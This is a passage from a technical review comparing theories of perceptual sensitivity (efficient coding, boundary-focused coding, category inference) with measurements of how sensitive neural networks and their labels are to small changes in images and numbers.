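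Ganguli and Simoncelli derived the same rule from a model with a fixed number of neurons and a fixed average firing rate. Each neuron responds most to one value of the feature and less to values further away. In the best arrangement, neurons are most numerous and most selective around common values, and all have the same maximum response. Ganguli and Simoncelli compared this prediction with published recordings from cats and monkeys. For four features, it explained 40% to 69% of the variation in how selective the neurons were, nearly as much as a curve with two more adjustable parameters. These recordings support the theory independently of human thresholds.

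The derivation assumes that the noise in different neurons is independent, although the result also holds for some kinds of correlated noise. It also assumes that selectivity increases in proportion to the number of neurons around a value. A more serious restriction is that it covers only one feature at a time, and Ganguli and Simoncelli say that extending it to several features is not straightforward.

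### Other objectives and limits

If the system minimised the average squared error in estimating x, under the same budget, thresholds would be proportional to 1/p(x)^(1/3). A stimulus eight times rarer than another would have a threshold only twice as high. If separate limits applied to the number of neurons and to their firing, the exponent would fall to a quarter. Mao, Rothkopf and Stocker (2025) note in *Adaptation optimizes sensory encoding for future stimuli* that many objectives lead to some power of the density. Common stimuli still have lower thresholds, but how much lower depends on the objective. Ganguli and Simoncelli found that an objective based on discrimination performance fitted their data much less well than one based on information.

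The same code can maximise both information and correct answers. *Efficient sampling and noisy decisions* (Heng, Woodford and Polania, 2020) models a system of identical units that each give a yes-or-no response to a magnitude. With many units, one code is best for both goals, and √J is again proportional to density. The best code changes if the goal is to choose the more valuable of two options, because confusing options of nearly equal value loses little. It also changes if learning the distribution of stimuli takes a lot of resources. When people judged which of two displays contained more items, their choices best fitted a model that maximises correct answers using limited knowledge of how often each number occurs.

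Mao and colleagues tested whether recent experience redistributes precision across orientations without changing the total. Five people looked for a minute at a pattern with a single slanted orientation, then judged which of two test patterns was turned further clockwise. Compared with a control pattern that contained all orientations equally, the slanted pattern improved discrimination at its own orientation and made it slightly worse at somewhat different ones. The estimated total of √J hardly changed, as expected if total precision is fixed. Discrimination also improved a little at right angles to the slanted pattern. The frequency of orientations in the experiment doesn't explain this, since the slanted pattern contained almost nothing at right angles.

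### Perception as inference about categories

A listener who hears a noisy vowel can use knowledge of the language to infer what the speaker meant to say. *The Influence of Categories on Perception* (Feldman, Griffiths and Morgan, 2009) models this inference to explain the magnet effect. In the model, a speaker chooses a category and aims for a target sound, drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and variance σc². Noise in speaking, transmission and hearing, with variance σS², turns the target into the sound S that the listener hears. The listener tries to recover the target as well as its category, because the exact pronunciation also carries information about neighbouring sounds and the speaker's mood.

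If there is only one category, the best estimate of the target is a weighted average of the sound and the category mean:

estimate = (σc² S + σS² μ) / (σc² + σS²).

More noise gives the mean more weight. A change in S moves the estimate by σc²/(σc² + σS²) times that amount, however far S is from the mean. With a single category, the model therefore shrinks all differences by the same proportion and produces no magnet effect, because sounds near the best example are no harder to tell apart than others.

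With two categories of equal variance, the estimate uses an average of the two category means in place of μ, with each mean weighted by the probability that the sound came from that category. Well inside a category these weights barely change, so perceived differences shrink as before. Near the boundary, a small change in S quickly shifts weight from one mean to the other. If the means are more than two standard deviations apart, with the standard deviation including both natural variation and noise, the estimate moves further than the sound did and perceptual space stretches there. If the means are closer, every difference shrinks.

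Feldman and colleagues applied the model to 13 evenly spaced vowels between those of "beet" and "bait". They took the category means and total variance from other data and adjusted only the balance between natural variation and noise. Another laboratory had estimated how far apart each pair of vowels sounds from how long listeners took to report a difference. The model's predicted distances between neighbouring vowels had a correlation of 0.97 with these estimates. With the fitted values, the model shrinks differences far from the category boundary to about 57% of their original size and enlarges differences at the boundary by about half.

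The model predicts stronger distortion when speech is noisier, and a further experiment by the same researchers supported this. It also predicts a stronger magnet effect in categories with little natural variation. This may be why the effect is easier to find in the vowel of "beet", which varies little along the dimension the researchers studied. The model doesn't explain why one experiment found the reverse effect in the vowel of "bought".

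Frequency affects perception differently in this account than under efficient coding. If one category becomes more common, the boundary and the stretched region both move towards the rarer one. Listeners do not become more precise within the common category.

The model predicts how far apart two sounds seem, but predicting thresholds from this requires a further assumption. If all the noise enters before the listener computes the estimate, stretching the scale enlarges random variation as much as real differences, so an ideal observer discriminates no better. Webster and MacLeod make the same point about nonlinear responses in general, which strongly affect discrimination only when the noise that limits performance enters afterwards. Listeners could still show a magnet effect without any loss of information if they report a difference only when two sounds seem far enough apart.

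### Precision where the category is uncertain

A system might instead only need to identify a stimulus's category. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2021), in *Categorical Perception*, argue that such a system should be most sensitive near category boundaries. A slight misreading of the stimulus can change the answer near a boundary but not well inside a category.

Their theory adds a second kind of Fisher information to J(x). Categorical Fisher information, F(x), measures how quickly the probabilities of the categories change with x. For two categories, if P is the probability of one of them, F(x) = (dP/dx)² / [P(1 − P)]. When there are many neurons, noise in the response reduces the available information about the category by

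½ ∫ [F(x)/J(x)] p(x) dx.

Keeping this loss small requires a high J wherever F is high, unless such stimuli almost never occur. The best allocation depends on what limits the system. *Category learning in deep neural networks* (Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal, 2025) shows that under one limit on information, the optimal J(x) equals F(x), while other limits give different relationships. With the fixed budget on √J from the efficient coding derivation, √J would be proportional to the cube root of p(x)F(x), so the best allocation would also depend on how often each stimulus occurs.

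If one category is more variable than the other, F and therefore sensitivity peak slightly to one side of the boundary. When stimuli vary in several ways and there are two categories, F is zero for changes that leave the category probabilities the same. A system that only needs to identify the category could therefore miss a change in an ambiguous stimulus if the change makes neither category more likely.

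*Mutual Information and Categorical Perception* reports a direct test in which people learned to sort unfamiliar shapes that varied in two dimensions. The experimenters measured discrimination before and after the learning. Discrimination of a feature improved in proportion to how much information that feature gave about the category. Because they measured the same people twice, it is unlikely that the features people got better at discriminating were just easier from the start.

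The magnet effect doesn't require the best example of a category to be the most common. *Category Structure and Categorical Perception Jointly Explained by Similarity-Based Information Theory* (Brasselet and Arleo, 2018) proposes that the perceptual system adjusts how similar items seem, so that members of a category seem alike and members of different categories seem different. Perceived similarity must still fall with physical distance, so the separation can't be perfect. The paper applies this theory both to categories whose items are all equally common and to categories whose central items are more common. Ordinary concepts can also have common members that aren't typical. For example, people often mention chickens but don't consider them good examples of birds.

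### A worked example

Suppose stimuli vary along one scale and come from two equally common Gaussian categories with means −2 and 2 and standard deviation 1. The boundary is at 0. The probability that a stimulus at x belongs to the upper category is P = 1/(1 + e^(−4x)), and its slope is 4P(1 − P).

The example uses an ambiguous stimulus at 0, a typical one at 2 and an outlying one at 5. The last four rows of the table give each predicted threshold relative to the typical stimulus's threshold. For category inference, the example assumes that half the variance is noise and that more noise enters after the estimate.

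| | Ambiguous (x = 0) | Typical (x = 2) | Outlying (x = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density | 0.054 | 0.20 | 0.0022 |
| Slope of category probability | 1 | 0.0013 | 0.000000008 |
| Threshold: efficient coding | 3.7 | 1 | 90 |
| Threshold: boundary-focused coding, J = F | 0.037 | 1 | 400 |
| Threshold: boundary-focused coding, fixed budget | 0.17 | 1 | 245 |
| Threshold: category inference | 0.20 | 1 | 1.0 |

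The values in the efficient coding row are ratios of the densities, 0.20/0.054 = 3.7 and 0.20/0.0022 ≈ 90. For boundary-focused coding with J = F, the values of √F are 2, 0.073 and 0.00018. The ambiguous stimulus therefore has a threshold 27 times lower than the typical one, whereas efficient coding predicts a higher one.

Both coding theories predict the highest threshold for the outlying stimulus. Category inference predicts almost the same threshold for the outlying and typical stimuli, because the category is practically certain at both points and differences shrink equally. The predicted factors of 90 and 400 are unrealistic for people, because they depend on the assumptions that the system has no other use for precision and that it has learned the exact shape of a distribution whose extremes it rarely encounters.

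If the category means were less than two standard deviations apart, the density would peak at the boundary. Efficient coding and boundary-focused coding would then both predict the lowest threshold there, so an experiment with categories that overlap this much could not distinguish between them.

How easily a stimulus's label changes depends instead on its distance from the boundary, which is 0, 2 or 5 for these stimuli. Moving a stimulus across the boundary, from −0.05 to 0.05, changes its more probable category whichever account is right. The outlying stimulus would keep its label after any change smaller than 5.

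### Saturation and crowding in face perception

Neurons have a maximum response rate. In the saturation account that Webster and MacLeod discuss, the visual system represents a face by how much it differs from the average, and neural responses rise steeply near the average and flatten further out. Two faces near the average therefore produce clearly different responses, while two extreme faces both produce responses close to the maximum.

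Saturation can make coding efficient. If the slope of a response is proportional to the density of stimuli, the response changes most where stimuli are common. Colour vision fits this pattern well. People discriminate colours best near white, or near the background colour their eyes have adapted to, and much less well once colours differ from the background by about ten times the smallest noticeable amount.

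Faces fit this explanation less well. Some experiments find slightly better discrimination near the average, but in another, people judged the height of the eyes or mouth equally well near the average and far from it. Webster and MacLeod suggest that most of the noise may arise before the brain compares a face with the average, in which case saturation would affect signal and noise alike. Observers might also judge the distance between the eyes as they would any other distance, without relying on face perception.

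Dakin and Omigie, whose observers did best with faces of intermediate distinctiveness, fitted a response curve that accelerates slightly before it saturates. The response is proportional to xⁿ/(bⁿ + xⁿ), where x is the distance from the average face, b is a constant and n was between about 1.1 and 1.5. The curve is steepest at the average face when n is 1, and further out when n is larger. For each of the two researchers, a single curve rescaled for each face reproduced that person's thresholds well. But they derived the curve from those same thresholds, so it describes the results without explaining why the brain would respond this way.

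The crowding account predicts that unusual faces are easier to tell apart. In this account, each remembered face is a point in a space centred on the average face. Most faces lie close together near the centre, but an unusual face has few neighbours that people could mistake for it. Chauhan and colleagues describe related work in which an equal blend of a typical and an unusual face looks more like the unusual one, as if that face occupied a larger region of the space. They themselves suggest that a friend's face also occupies a larger region, even when it lies near the crowded centre. Crowding does not explain this, so familiarity would have to enlarge the region separately.

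The crowding explanation, like the memory studies, mainly concerns mistaking one person for another. When two versions of one face are on the screen together, the observer can compare them directly, so it is less clear why other remembered faces would interfere.

### Which findings fit

Efficient coding best explains the results for orientation and recent exposure, where thresholds are lower for common stimuli. Under this theory, differences between tasks should multiply all orientation thresholds by the same factor, so the ratio between diagonal and vertical thresholds should stay constant. But this ratio varied widely between experiments. The theory also doesn't predict the advantage for sounds that were both rare and extreme.

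The best example of a vowel is not always the most common sound, so poor discrimination around it does not necessarily contradict efficient coding. In the series from "beet" to "bait", listeners preferred the second and third vowels, while the average pronunciation by male speakers was closer to the fifth. But discrimination was best between the sixth and the ninth, around the category boundary, as category inference and boundary-focused coding predict. The vowel results therefore still favour an explanation based on categories.

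Learned categories cannot explain the boundary peaks in infants and animals. Category inference also has difficulty explaining the vowel experiment in which a narrower range of sounds removed the peak but not the magnet effect. If the narrower range made listeners certain of the category, the model would predict equal shrinkage everywhere. Rodd and Chen conclude that the peak and the magnet effect appear to arise from different processes.

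There is little evidence either way for outlying stimuli, but seven listeners did worse with melodies outside the normal range, which fits both coding theories better than category inference.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

The decisive comparison would vary how often people see each shape independently of where the category boundary lies. People could learto sort unfamiliar shapes that vary along one scale from 0 to 100. Half the people would learn a boundary at 35 and the other half a boundary at 65. Within each half, some would see mostly shapes near 35 and others mostly shapes near 65. The experimenter would measure thresholds along the whole scale before and after training.

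Efficient coding predicts the largest improvement at the most frequent shapes, and boundary-focused coding with J equal to F predicts it near the boundary, regardless of where the frequent shapes lie relative to the boundary. If the system has a fixed budget, both frequency and closeness to the boundary would matter, and the improvement at the boundary would be larger when shapes there are common. The frequent shapes should form a single cluster, because Feldman and colleagues report that people get better at telling separate clusters apart even when both have the same label. A further group could see the same shapes without learning any categories, to measure the effect of frequency alone.

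To distinguish boundary-focused coding from category inference, the experimenter could add visual noise to the shapes after training. Category inference predicts that people will rely more on the category means as noise increases, so the difference in perceived spacing between the boundary and the middle of a category should grow. Under boundary-focused coding, the difference comes from what people have already learned, and the theory does not by itself predict that noise will increase it. The tests should also include shapes from beyond the training range. Both coding theories predict much higher thresholds there, while category inference predicts thresholds about as low as those in the middle of a category.

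## Sensitivity inside networks, measured as in perception experiments

Researchers have to infer a person's sensitivity from that person's choices, but they can compute it directly for each layer of a neural network. They can also retrain the network on altered images to find out what causes its sensitivity. Like people, trained networks are more sensitive to common features and near the boundaries between categories.

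### Stripes and colours

Benjamin and colleagues tested three networks trained to recognise objects in ImageNet photographs. Two, VGG16 and ResNet18, are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. The third was a vision transformer, which works largely without such filters. The test images were patches of parallel stripes that fade towards the edges. For each layer, they computed the squared sensitivity to a small rotation of the stripes, averaged over ten positions so that the result would not depend on where the dark stripes fell.

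Like people, all three networks were most sensitive near horizontal and vertical orientations. The effect was stronger in deeper layers and absent in networks with random initial weights. It also disappeared when the researchers shuffled the weights within each part of a trained network, which preserves their sizes but destroys what the network has learned.

Benjamin and colleagues then rotated every ImageNet image by 45° and trained new convolutional networks on the result. These networks were less sensitive to horizontal and vertical stripes and more sensitive to diagonal ones. However, they still had some extra sensitivity to horizontal and vertical stripes, whereas the pattern of sensitivity would have turned by the full 45° if the images alone determined it.

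This remaining part comes from the architecture. Some networks, such as the older AlexNet, pool their responses, combining those within small overlapping squares. The researchers found that arranging these squares on a rectangular grid by itself makes a network more sensitive to horizontal and vertical stripes.

A rectangular grid should not favour any colour, so the researchers repeated the test with hue. They showed ResNet18 uniformly coloured images and measured how its responses changed as the hue changed. They estimated how common each hue is by counting the strongly coloured pixels in the ImageNet training set. Sensitivity was higher for more common hues and peaked at roughly the same hues as human sensitivity. When they shifted the hue of every training image by 90° and retrained the network, the peaks shifted correspondingly.

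Retraining shows that the training images cause the pattern, but not which property of the images is responsible. Rotating a photograph changes both which orientations are common and which ones help to identify the object. Shifting its hues does the same for color. Benjamin and colleagues also show results from only one network per condition, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

### Why training could favour common features

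Efficient coding explains the human pattern by a limit on precision. This explanation is hard to apply to these networks because they have no internal noise when in use, and their internal layers have more units than the image has pixels. Benjamin and colleagues suggest that the limit lies in learning. Networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the weights by a small step in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Features that vary a lot contribute more to the error, so the network learns them sooner. If training stops before the network has learned the other features, it remains more sensitive to the ones it learned first.

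They worked this out for linear networks, which only multiply their input by matrices. Suppose a network with one matrix W must reproduce its input x, so its output is Wx. The perfect solution leaves every image unchanged, which makes the output equally sensitive to every kind of change in the image. Any unevenness in sensitivity must therefore come from incomplete learning.

A set of images can be broken down into principal components, which are patterns of light and dark whose strengths are uncorrelated across the images. In natural images, coarse patterns vary much more than fine detail. Let λᵢ be the variance of component i, and let σᵢ be the factor by which the network multiplies that component, which is a singular value of W. The network removes the component when σᵢ = 0 and reproduces it exactly when σᵢ = 1. Changing the component by one unit changes the output by σᵢ, so the squared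 sensitivity is σᵢ².

The component's average contribution to the error is λᵢ(1 − σᵢ)². Gradient descent changes σᵢ in proportion to the slope of this error, which gives, in suitable units of time,

dσᵢ/dt = λᵢ(1 − σᵢ), and therefore σᵢ = 1 − exp(−λᵢt) if σᵢ starts at zero.

Benjamin and colleagues call λᵢ a standard deviation, but in their derivation it is the variance. The equation assumes that the matrix is aligned with the principal components from the start, which is approximately true when the initial weights are very small.

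For example, take two components with variances 4 and 1:

| Training time | σ, high variance | σ, low variance | Squared sensitivities | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.22 | 0.40 and 0.05 | 8.2 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.63 | 0.96 and 0.40 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 and 0.90 | 1.1 |

The difference in sensitivity is large early in training and disappears if training continues long enough. Adding layers makes the difference larger. With two matrices instead of one, the equation becomes dσᵢ/dt = 2λᵢσᵢ(1 − σᵢ), so a component grows slowly while its σᵢ is small. If both components start at σᵢ = 0.01, they reach 0.97 and 0.07 at time 1, and their squared sensitivities differ by a factor of almost 200.

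If a feature is either present or absent and appears in a share p of images, its variance is p(1 − p). For rare features, this is close to the frequency p, but a feature that appears in 99% of images has the same variance as one that appears in 1%. The theory therefore predicts low sensitivity to features that are almost always present.

The theory also concerns directions of change and does not distinguish typical from atypical images. In a linear network, a given change in pixel values has the same effect on the output however unusual the starting image is. The network's sensitivity to rotation can still differ between vertical and diagonal stripes, because rotating them changes the pixels in different ways. Only a nonlinear network can respond differently to the same pixel change depending on how typical the image is.

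Classifiers learn to predict labels, so the equation for one matrix becomes dσᵢ/dt = tᵢ − λᵢσᵢ, where tᵢ is the covariance between the component and the label. The network never learns a component that is unrelated to the label. If two components are equally correlated with the label, the one with the larger variance has the larger tᵢ and grows faster at first. But each σᵢ eventually settles at tᵢ/λᵢ. With variances of 4 and 1, σᵢ for the high-variance component is about twice as large as the other early in training but only half as large at the end. A linear classifier is therefore more sensitive to common features only if training ends early.

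Benjamin and colleagues also trained a small nonlinear network to sort striped images into 60 groups by angle. The most common angles were three times as frequent as the rarest. Frequent angles would normally give the network more total information about their labels, so the researchers equalized this by randomly deleting labels, more often for common angles. The first layer still became more sensitive to common angles. Category boundaries can't explain this, because they were evenly spaced, 3° apart. This experiment separates the effect of frequency from that of usefulness, which retraining on altered photographs could not do.

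### Noise in probable and improbable images

Stripes and uniform colours are much simpler than photographs. *On the Relation Between Statistical Learning and Perceptual Distances* (Hepburn, Laparra and colleagues, 2021) studied whole images using perceptual distances, which are programs that predict how different two images will look to people. The programs replace human observers, because nobody could measure people's sensitivity to changes in tens of thousands of images.

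The researchers added faint random noise to small photographs. They defined sensitivity as the perceptual distance between the original and the noisy version divided by the distance in pixel values. They measured typicality with PixelCNN++, a network that estimates how probable an image is. For the faintest noise, the rank correlation between sensitivity and probability was 0.51 with one measure of perceptual distance and 0.63 with another. Both correlations weakened as the noise increased.

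*Image Statistics Predict the Sensitivity of Perceptual Quality Metrics* (Hepburn, Laparra and colleagues, 2023), a larger study, tested five perceptual distances on 48,046 images, using just-visible noise of about 2% of the range of colour values. The best single predictor of sensitivity was the probability of the noisy image. A simple formula based on it had an average correlation of 0.74 with the sensitivities of the five distances, and adding the original image's contrast raised the average correlation to 0.77. The relationship varied between distances, and one of them was most sensitive for images of middling probability.

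Two of the five distances, LPIPS and DISTS, compare the internal responses of networks trained to recognise objects. They therefore provide evidence about classifiers as well as approximating human perception, although their designers also adjusted them to match human judgments. Both were at least as closely related to image probability as the two distances in the earlier study.

Hepburn and colleagues also had six people compare pairs of original and noisy images and choose the pair in which the difference was harder to see. One person's results correlated at about 0.92 with the combined results of the other five. The perceptual distances correlated with those five people's results at between 0.7 and 0.8, and the formulas based on image probability did about as well.

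These correlations may not be due to typicality. Like the density models described earlier, PixelCNN++ gives smooth images higher probabilities than cluttered ones. People find noise easier to see on a smooth surface than on a busy texture, an effect called masking. Sensitivity to noise could therefore be higher for an image of a plain wall because the wall is smooth, whether or not plain walls are common. The small improvement from adding contrast does not settle this, because contrast overlaps with probability and is only a rough measure of texture. A better test would compare images that are equally smooth but differ in how common their contents are.

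Hepburn and colleagues also studied autoencoders, which compress an input and then reconstruct it. In 2021, they trained autoencoders on points in a plane drawn from a known probability distribution. The compressed representation was more sensitive to changes in more probable points, with a correlation of up to 0.90 between sensitivity and probability. The correlation was weaker for the reconstructed points, between 0.31 and 0.49. Autoencoders trained on photographs produced distances that agreed fairly well with human ratings of 3,000 distorted images (correlation up to 0.77), but that comparison did not involve the images' probability.

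### Expansion at category boundaries

Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal tested networks for categorical perception in 2021, using gradual series of images much as psychologists do. They turned a handwritten 4 into a 9 by blending the two digits' compressed representations in an autoencoder, which gives images that still look like digits. They then measured the cosine distance between a layer's responses to each image and the next. This distance depends on the pattern of responses across units, not on the responses' overall strength.

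Before training, the distance between neighbours was about the same along the whole series. After training, it peaked where the network's answer changed from 4 to 9. Researchers call this expansion, meaning that equal steps in the image produce larger steps in the internal response. The researchers averaged 1,650 such series for a network with three internal layers. The peak appeared in every layer and was more pronounced in deeper ones. They had kept only series in which the network gave the two digits a combined probability above 95% throughout, so the result applies to ambiguous images and does not cover outlying ones.

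They obtained a similar result with photographs. A convolutional network learned to tell cats from dogs with about 95% accuracy. The researchers then showed it series of images that changed one dog into a cat, that cat into another cat, and so on back to the first dog. The first layers had no peak in sensitivity between cats and dogs. Their responses mostly followed differences in pixel values, and changed most when a tongue appeared in the picture. The last internal layer distinguished neighbouring images only when they were on opposite sides of the boundary. Layers in between had a clear peak at the boundary but also distinguished one dog from another.

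The simplest of these experiments does not separate the effects of the boundary and of frequency, because its two categories of numbers overlap so much that the most common inputs lie at the boundary. A version with two features separates them better, because inputs at the boundary were about 28% less common than inputs at a category's average. The researchers added noise to the network's responses and calculated which inputs would have produced the same responses without noise. As training progressed, the range of these inputs narrowed near the boundary, and it was narrowest in the direction that crosses the boundary. Unlike frequency alone, boundary-focused coding predicts this result.

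In 2025, Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal calculated the Fisher information itself for a small network with noisy units, which had learned to sort points in a plane into three categories. After training, the information was greatest near the boundaries and was mainly about movement across them. During training, information about movement along a boundary shrank relative to information about movement across it, except where all three categories met.

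Their mathematical analysis shows that, with M categories, the category probabilities can respond to small changes in at most M − 1 independent directions around any given input. For a classifier with 1,000 categories, that is at most 999 of the 150,528 directions in which an image of the size described earlier can change. Real classifiers also respond to other directions, since even the layers that separated cats from dogs most clearly, except the last, responded to differences between dogs.

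### Numbers in language models

An expansion can also occur at a boundary that a network did not learn as a category. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (Cacioli, 2026) tested six language models with 3.8 to 9.2 billion parameters. The models read sentences containing numbers from 4 to 20, and Cacioli measured the distance between their internal responses to each pair of numbers. He compared two formulas for predicting these distances. One used only the difference between the numbers' logarithms, while the other also added a fixed amount when a one-digit number was paired with a two-digit number.

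In the main analysis, the formula with the added amount was better at every middle layer of all six models. The step from 9 to 10 was 1.4 to 2.3 times the average step elsewhere. Steps around 15, where the number of digits does not change, showed no such expansion. The effect was much stronger at 100 than at 10, and very small at 150.

Only two of the models could reliably identify which side of the boundary at 10 a number was on. The models showed no expansion between cold and hot temperatures, although language has words for that distinction. Cacioli concludes that a change in how numbers are written is enough to cause expansion, even in a model that cannot identify the categories.

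Round numbers are unusually common in text, so frequency might contribute. But the frequency of 10 alone would not explain why the added amount applies to every pair on opposite sides of the boundary, such as 7 and 13. The result does not contradict the findings on image classifiers, which had no peak before training and learned categories with definite labels. But it means that an expansion at a boundary is not enough to show that a network has learned the category.

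### Can one network show both patterns?

Expansion at category boundaries is weak or absent in the early layers of convolutional networks, but the orientation effect that Benjamin and colleagues found also becomes stronger with depth. The evidence therefore supports the idea that late layers favour category boundaries, but not the idea that early layers favour common features.

Both groups studied VGG16. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal used an index that compares distances between images of the same category with distances between images of different categories. In the first layers, the index was close to its value in an untrained network, and it rose towards the output. The deep layers therefore favour common orientations and also separate the categories, so both patterns plausibly coexist there. However, the index does not measure sensitivity to small changes near a category boundary.

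The two patterns are easier to reconcile when they involve different directions of change. Suppose a network tells cars from trucks by shape, and background hue is irrelevant to that task. The network could respond strongly both to a small change of shape when the vehicle is ambiguous and to a small change of hue when the background has a common colour.

Invented numbers can show how this would affect a measurement with random noise. Suppose a network's sensitivity is 3 to shape and 1 to hue for an ambiguous picture with an unusual background, and 1 to shape and 2 to hue for a typical picture. Noise that changes both features equally produces an average squared response proportional to 9 + 1 = 10 for the ambiguous picture and 1 + 4 = 5 for the typical one. With ten features like hue, the totals would be 19 and 41, so the network would be more sensitive to noise in the typical picture. A network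 could therefore respond more to random noise in common images, as LPIPS and DISTS generally do, and still have expanded boundaries between its categories.

The patterns conflict when the category changes at rare values of a single feature. Boundary-focused coding allows for both considerations, so the outcome depends on what limits the network and how much rarer inputs are at the boundary.

Sorting stripes by angle could provide a direct test. An experimenter could use two categories instead of 60, place the boundary at a rare angle, and compare each layer's sensitivity there with its sensitivity at the most common angles. Training several copies of the network for different lengths of time would also show whether greater sensitivity to common angles fades, as the linear theory predicts.

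### From internal responses to answers

A large internal change need not affect the network's answer. Benjamin and colleagues' measure adds up the changes in all of a layer's units, including changes that later layers cancel out or that raise all the logits equally. Cacioli tested the connection between internal changes and the answer in one language model, which had to say which of two numbers was larger. The test altered the model's internal responses in the direction that separates one-digit from two-digit numbers. This changed the gap between the logits of the two answers by 0.62 when done at an early layer but by only 0.02 at a middle layer, although the expansion at the boundary was strongest in the middle and later layers.

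Expansion at a boundary also protects the answer only against noise that arises inside the network. Stretching the representation makes this noise equivalent to a smaller change in the image, so the noise is less likely to carry the response across the boundary. Stretching also makes the internal response to a change in the image larger, but it leaves the image just as close to the boundary, so it does not protect against such changes. Most classifiers have no internal noise when in use, so expansion by itself does not make their labels more stable.

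Most of these experiments also changed one feature at a time, such as an angle, a hue or the position in a series running from one digit to another. Hepburn and colleagues added noise to whole photographs, but they measured perceptual distance, which does not assign images to categories that noise could change. Measuring the robustness of a classifier's decisions requires images that belong to one of its categories, and stripes and uniform colours do not belong to any ImageNet category.

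## Classifier decisions on typical and atypical images

In 2018, Azulay and Weiss measured how often a small change to a photograph altered the label it received from well-known convolutional networks of the time. Each photograph belonged to one of the networks' categories. The label almost never changed for the most typical photographs, but it changed nearly 30% of the time for the least typical ones. Some of this difference may come from the networks' confidence rather than from typicality itself.

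### One-pixel changes to ImageNet photographs

Azulay and Weiss made one-pixel changes in four ways. In the first, they chose a random square of the photograph, resized it to fit the network's input, and moved the square diagonally by one pixel. In the other three, they shrank the photograph until its shorter side was 100 pixels and placed it somewhere in a 224-by-224-pixel frame. For the second and third, they filled the rest of the frame with either black or colours that continued the photograph's edges, and moved the small photograph by one pixel. For the fourth, they filled the rest with black and enlarged the photograph by one pixel without moving it.

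The table gives the flip rates for two of these procedures. Keras and PyTorch are software libraries, each with its own trained copies of well-known networks.

| Network | Shifted crop | Small photograph shifted on black |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 (Keras) | 5% | 11% |
| VGG16 (PyTorch) | 6.2% | 18% |
| ResNet50 (Keras) | 14% | 29% |
| ResNet50 (PyTorch) | 6.1% | 20% |
| DenseNet121 (PyTorch) | 6.8% | 19% |

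The two copies of ResNet50 have the same design, but when the crop shifted, one changed its label more than twice as often as the other. Training details can evidently affect label stability as much as the choice of network does.

Shrinking a photograph makes it unusual in an artificial way, so a more direct test of typicality is useful. Azulay and Weiss took 1,000 ordinary ImageNet photographs, cropped them at the centre and shifted the crop. They scored each photograph by how strongly its features in ResNet50 correlated with those of its ten most similar training images. Flip rates were close to zero for the photographs with the highest scores and approached 0.3 for those with the lowest. The average change in the probability of the top category followed the same pattern. The curves were similar for all three networks tested, so it probably matters little that the typicality scores came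 from one of them. The networks were also trained on random crops, so unfamiliar image preparation can't explain the flips.

These typicality scores do not separate ambiguous images from outlying ones. Azulay and Weiss searched the whole training set for similar images, whatever their category, so a dog that looks halfway between two breeds could have many close matches and count as typical, although its label is uncertain. A photograph with a low score is outlying because little in the training set resembles it, but it may also be ambiguous, like the photograph of the distant dog among other objects.

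If atypical photographs tend to be cluttered, a one-pixel shift also changed their pixel values more than those of typical photographs. Azulay and Weiss did not adjust the flip rates for this difference.

### Why training protects mainly familiar images

A network made only of convolutions would not have this problem. Moving the image would move each layer's responses by the same amount, so their sum over all positions would stay the same. But most networks also subsample, keeping only some of the responses, such as every second one. Suppose a unit responds only when a dog's eye is exactly at the centre of the area it covers, and the network keeps only the responses at even positions. Moving the dog by one pixel can then make the response disappear.

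InceptionResNetV2, the deepest network that Azulay and Weiss tested, subsamples by a factor of about 60 in each direction, so only about one shift in 3,600 is certain to leave the total unchanged. They also trained classifiers on the responses of intermediate layers. Those that used early layers changed their label after fewer than 5% of one-pixel shifts, and this rate rose with the depth of the layer.

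Training on random crops could in principle make up for subsampling, because the network is as likely to see a photograph as the same photograph moved by one pixel, and it must give both the same label. Azulay and Weiss argue that this teaches the network to ignore shifts only in images that resemble the training images, since training doesn't penalise it for responding to shifts in other images. They tested this by varying the photograph's size within the frame. A one-pixel change altered the label about 10% of the time when the photograph nearly filled the frame, and about 30% of the time in the more modern networks when it was about 100 pixels wide.

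Size has a second effect here, because a one-pixel shift moves a 100-pixel photograph by 1% of its width but a 220-pixel one by less than 0.5%. Familiarity also matters. Azulay and Weiss trained networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories. One network trained on the original images, one on shrunken images placed on black, and one on enlarged and cropped images. The extra training made labels more stable mainly for the range of sizes that the network had trained on, so the networks had not learned to ignore position in general.

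Antialiasing, which blurs the responses before subsampling them, can also reduce the problem. In antialiased versions of the ImageNet networks, shifting a small photograph on a black background still changed the label about 15% of the time. When the crop was shifted instead, labels were stable for typical photographs but still changed up to 20% of the time for the least typical ones.

Blurring fails because networks also apply nonlinear steps, such as setting every value below some threshold to zero. In an example from Azulay and Weiss, one signal is a copy of another shifted by one position. After blurring and subsampling, the two signals become (0, 4, 4, 0) and (1, 6, 1, 0), which both add up to 8. If the next step keeps only values above 5, the first signal adds up to 0 and the second to 6. Whether this happens depends on the thresholds the network has learned, so robustness to shifts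 still depends partly on training, which works best for images similar to the training images.

Removing all subsampling keeps labels stable under shifts. On CIFAR-10, a network without subsampling reached about the same accuracy as a similar network with it, roughly 80%, and one-pixel shifts never changed its label, even for image sizes absent from its training. An atypical image's label is therefore unstable under shifts only if the network's design relies on training to cancel the effect of a shift. Networks without subsampling need a great deal of computation to run on large images, and they guarantee stable labels only under shifts, not under noise or adversarial perturbations.

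### Probabilities near the training images and far from them

Novak and colleagues studied a wider range of inputs, most of which are not pictures of anything. They trained a 20-layer network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and repeated the training 128 times to average out chance differences. They computed how sensitive the class probabilities were along three kinds of closed path through the space of possible images. Typicality here means closeness to the training images.

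The first kind of path was a random ellipse, which almost certainly passes nowhere near a real digit. The second passed through three training images of different digits, and the inputs between those images were overlays, such as a faint 3 on top of a faint 7. The third passed through three images of the same digit, whose overlays look more like real digits.

Sensitivity dropped sharply wherever a path came close to a training image and stayed about the same along the random ellipses. Sensitivity was higher between images of different digits than between images of the same digit. Overlays of different digits are both ambiguous and unlike the training images, so either property could explain the higher sensitivity.

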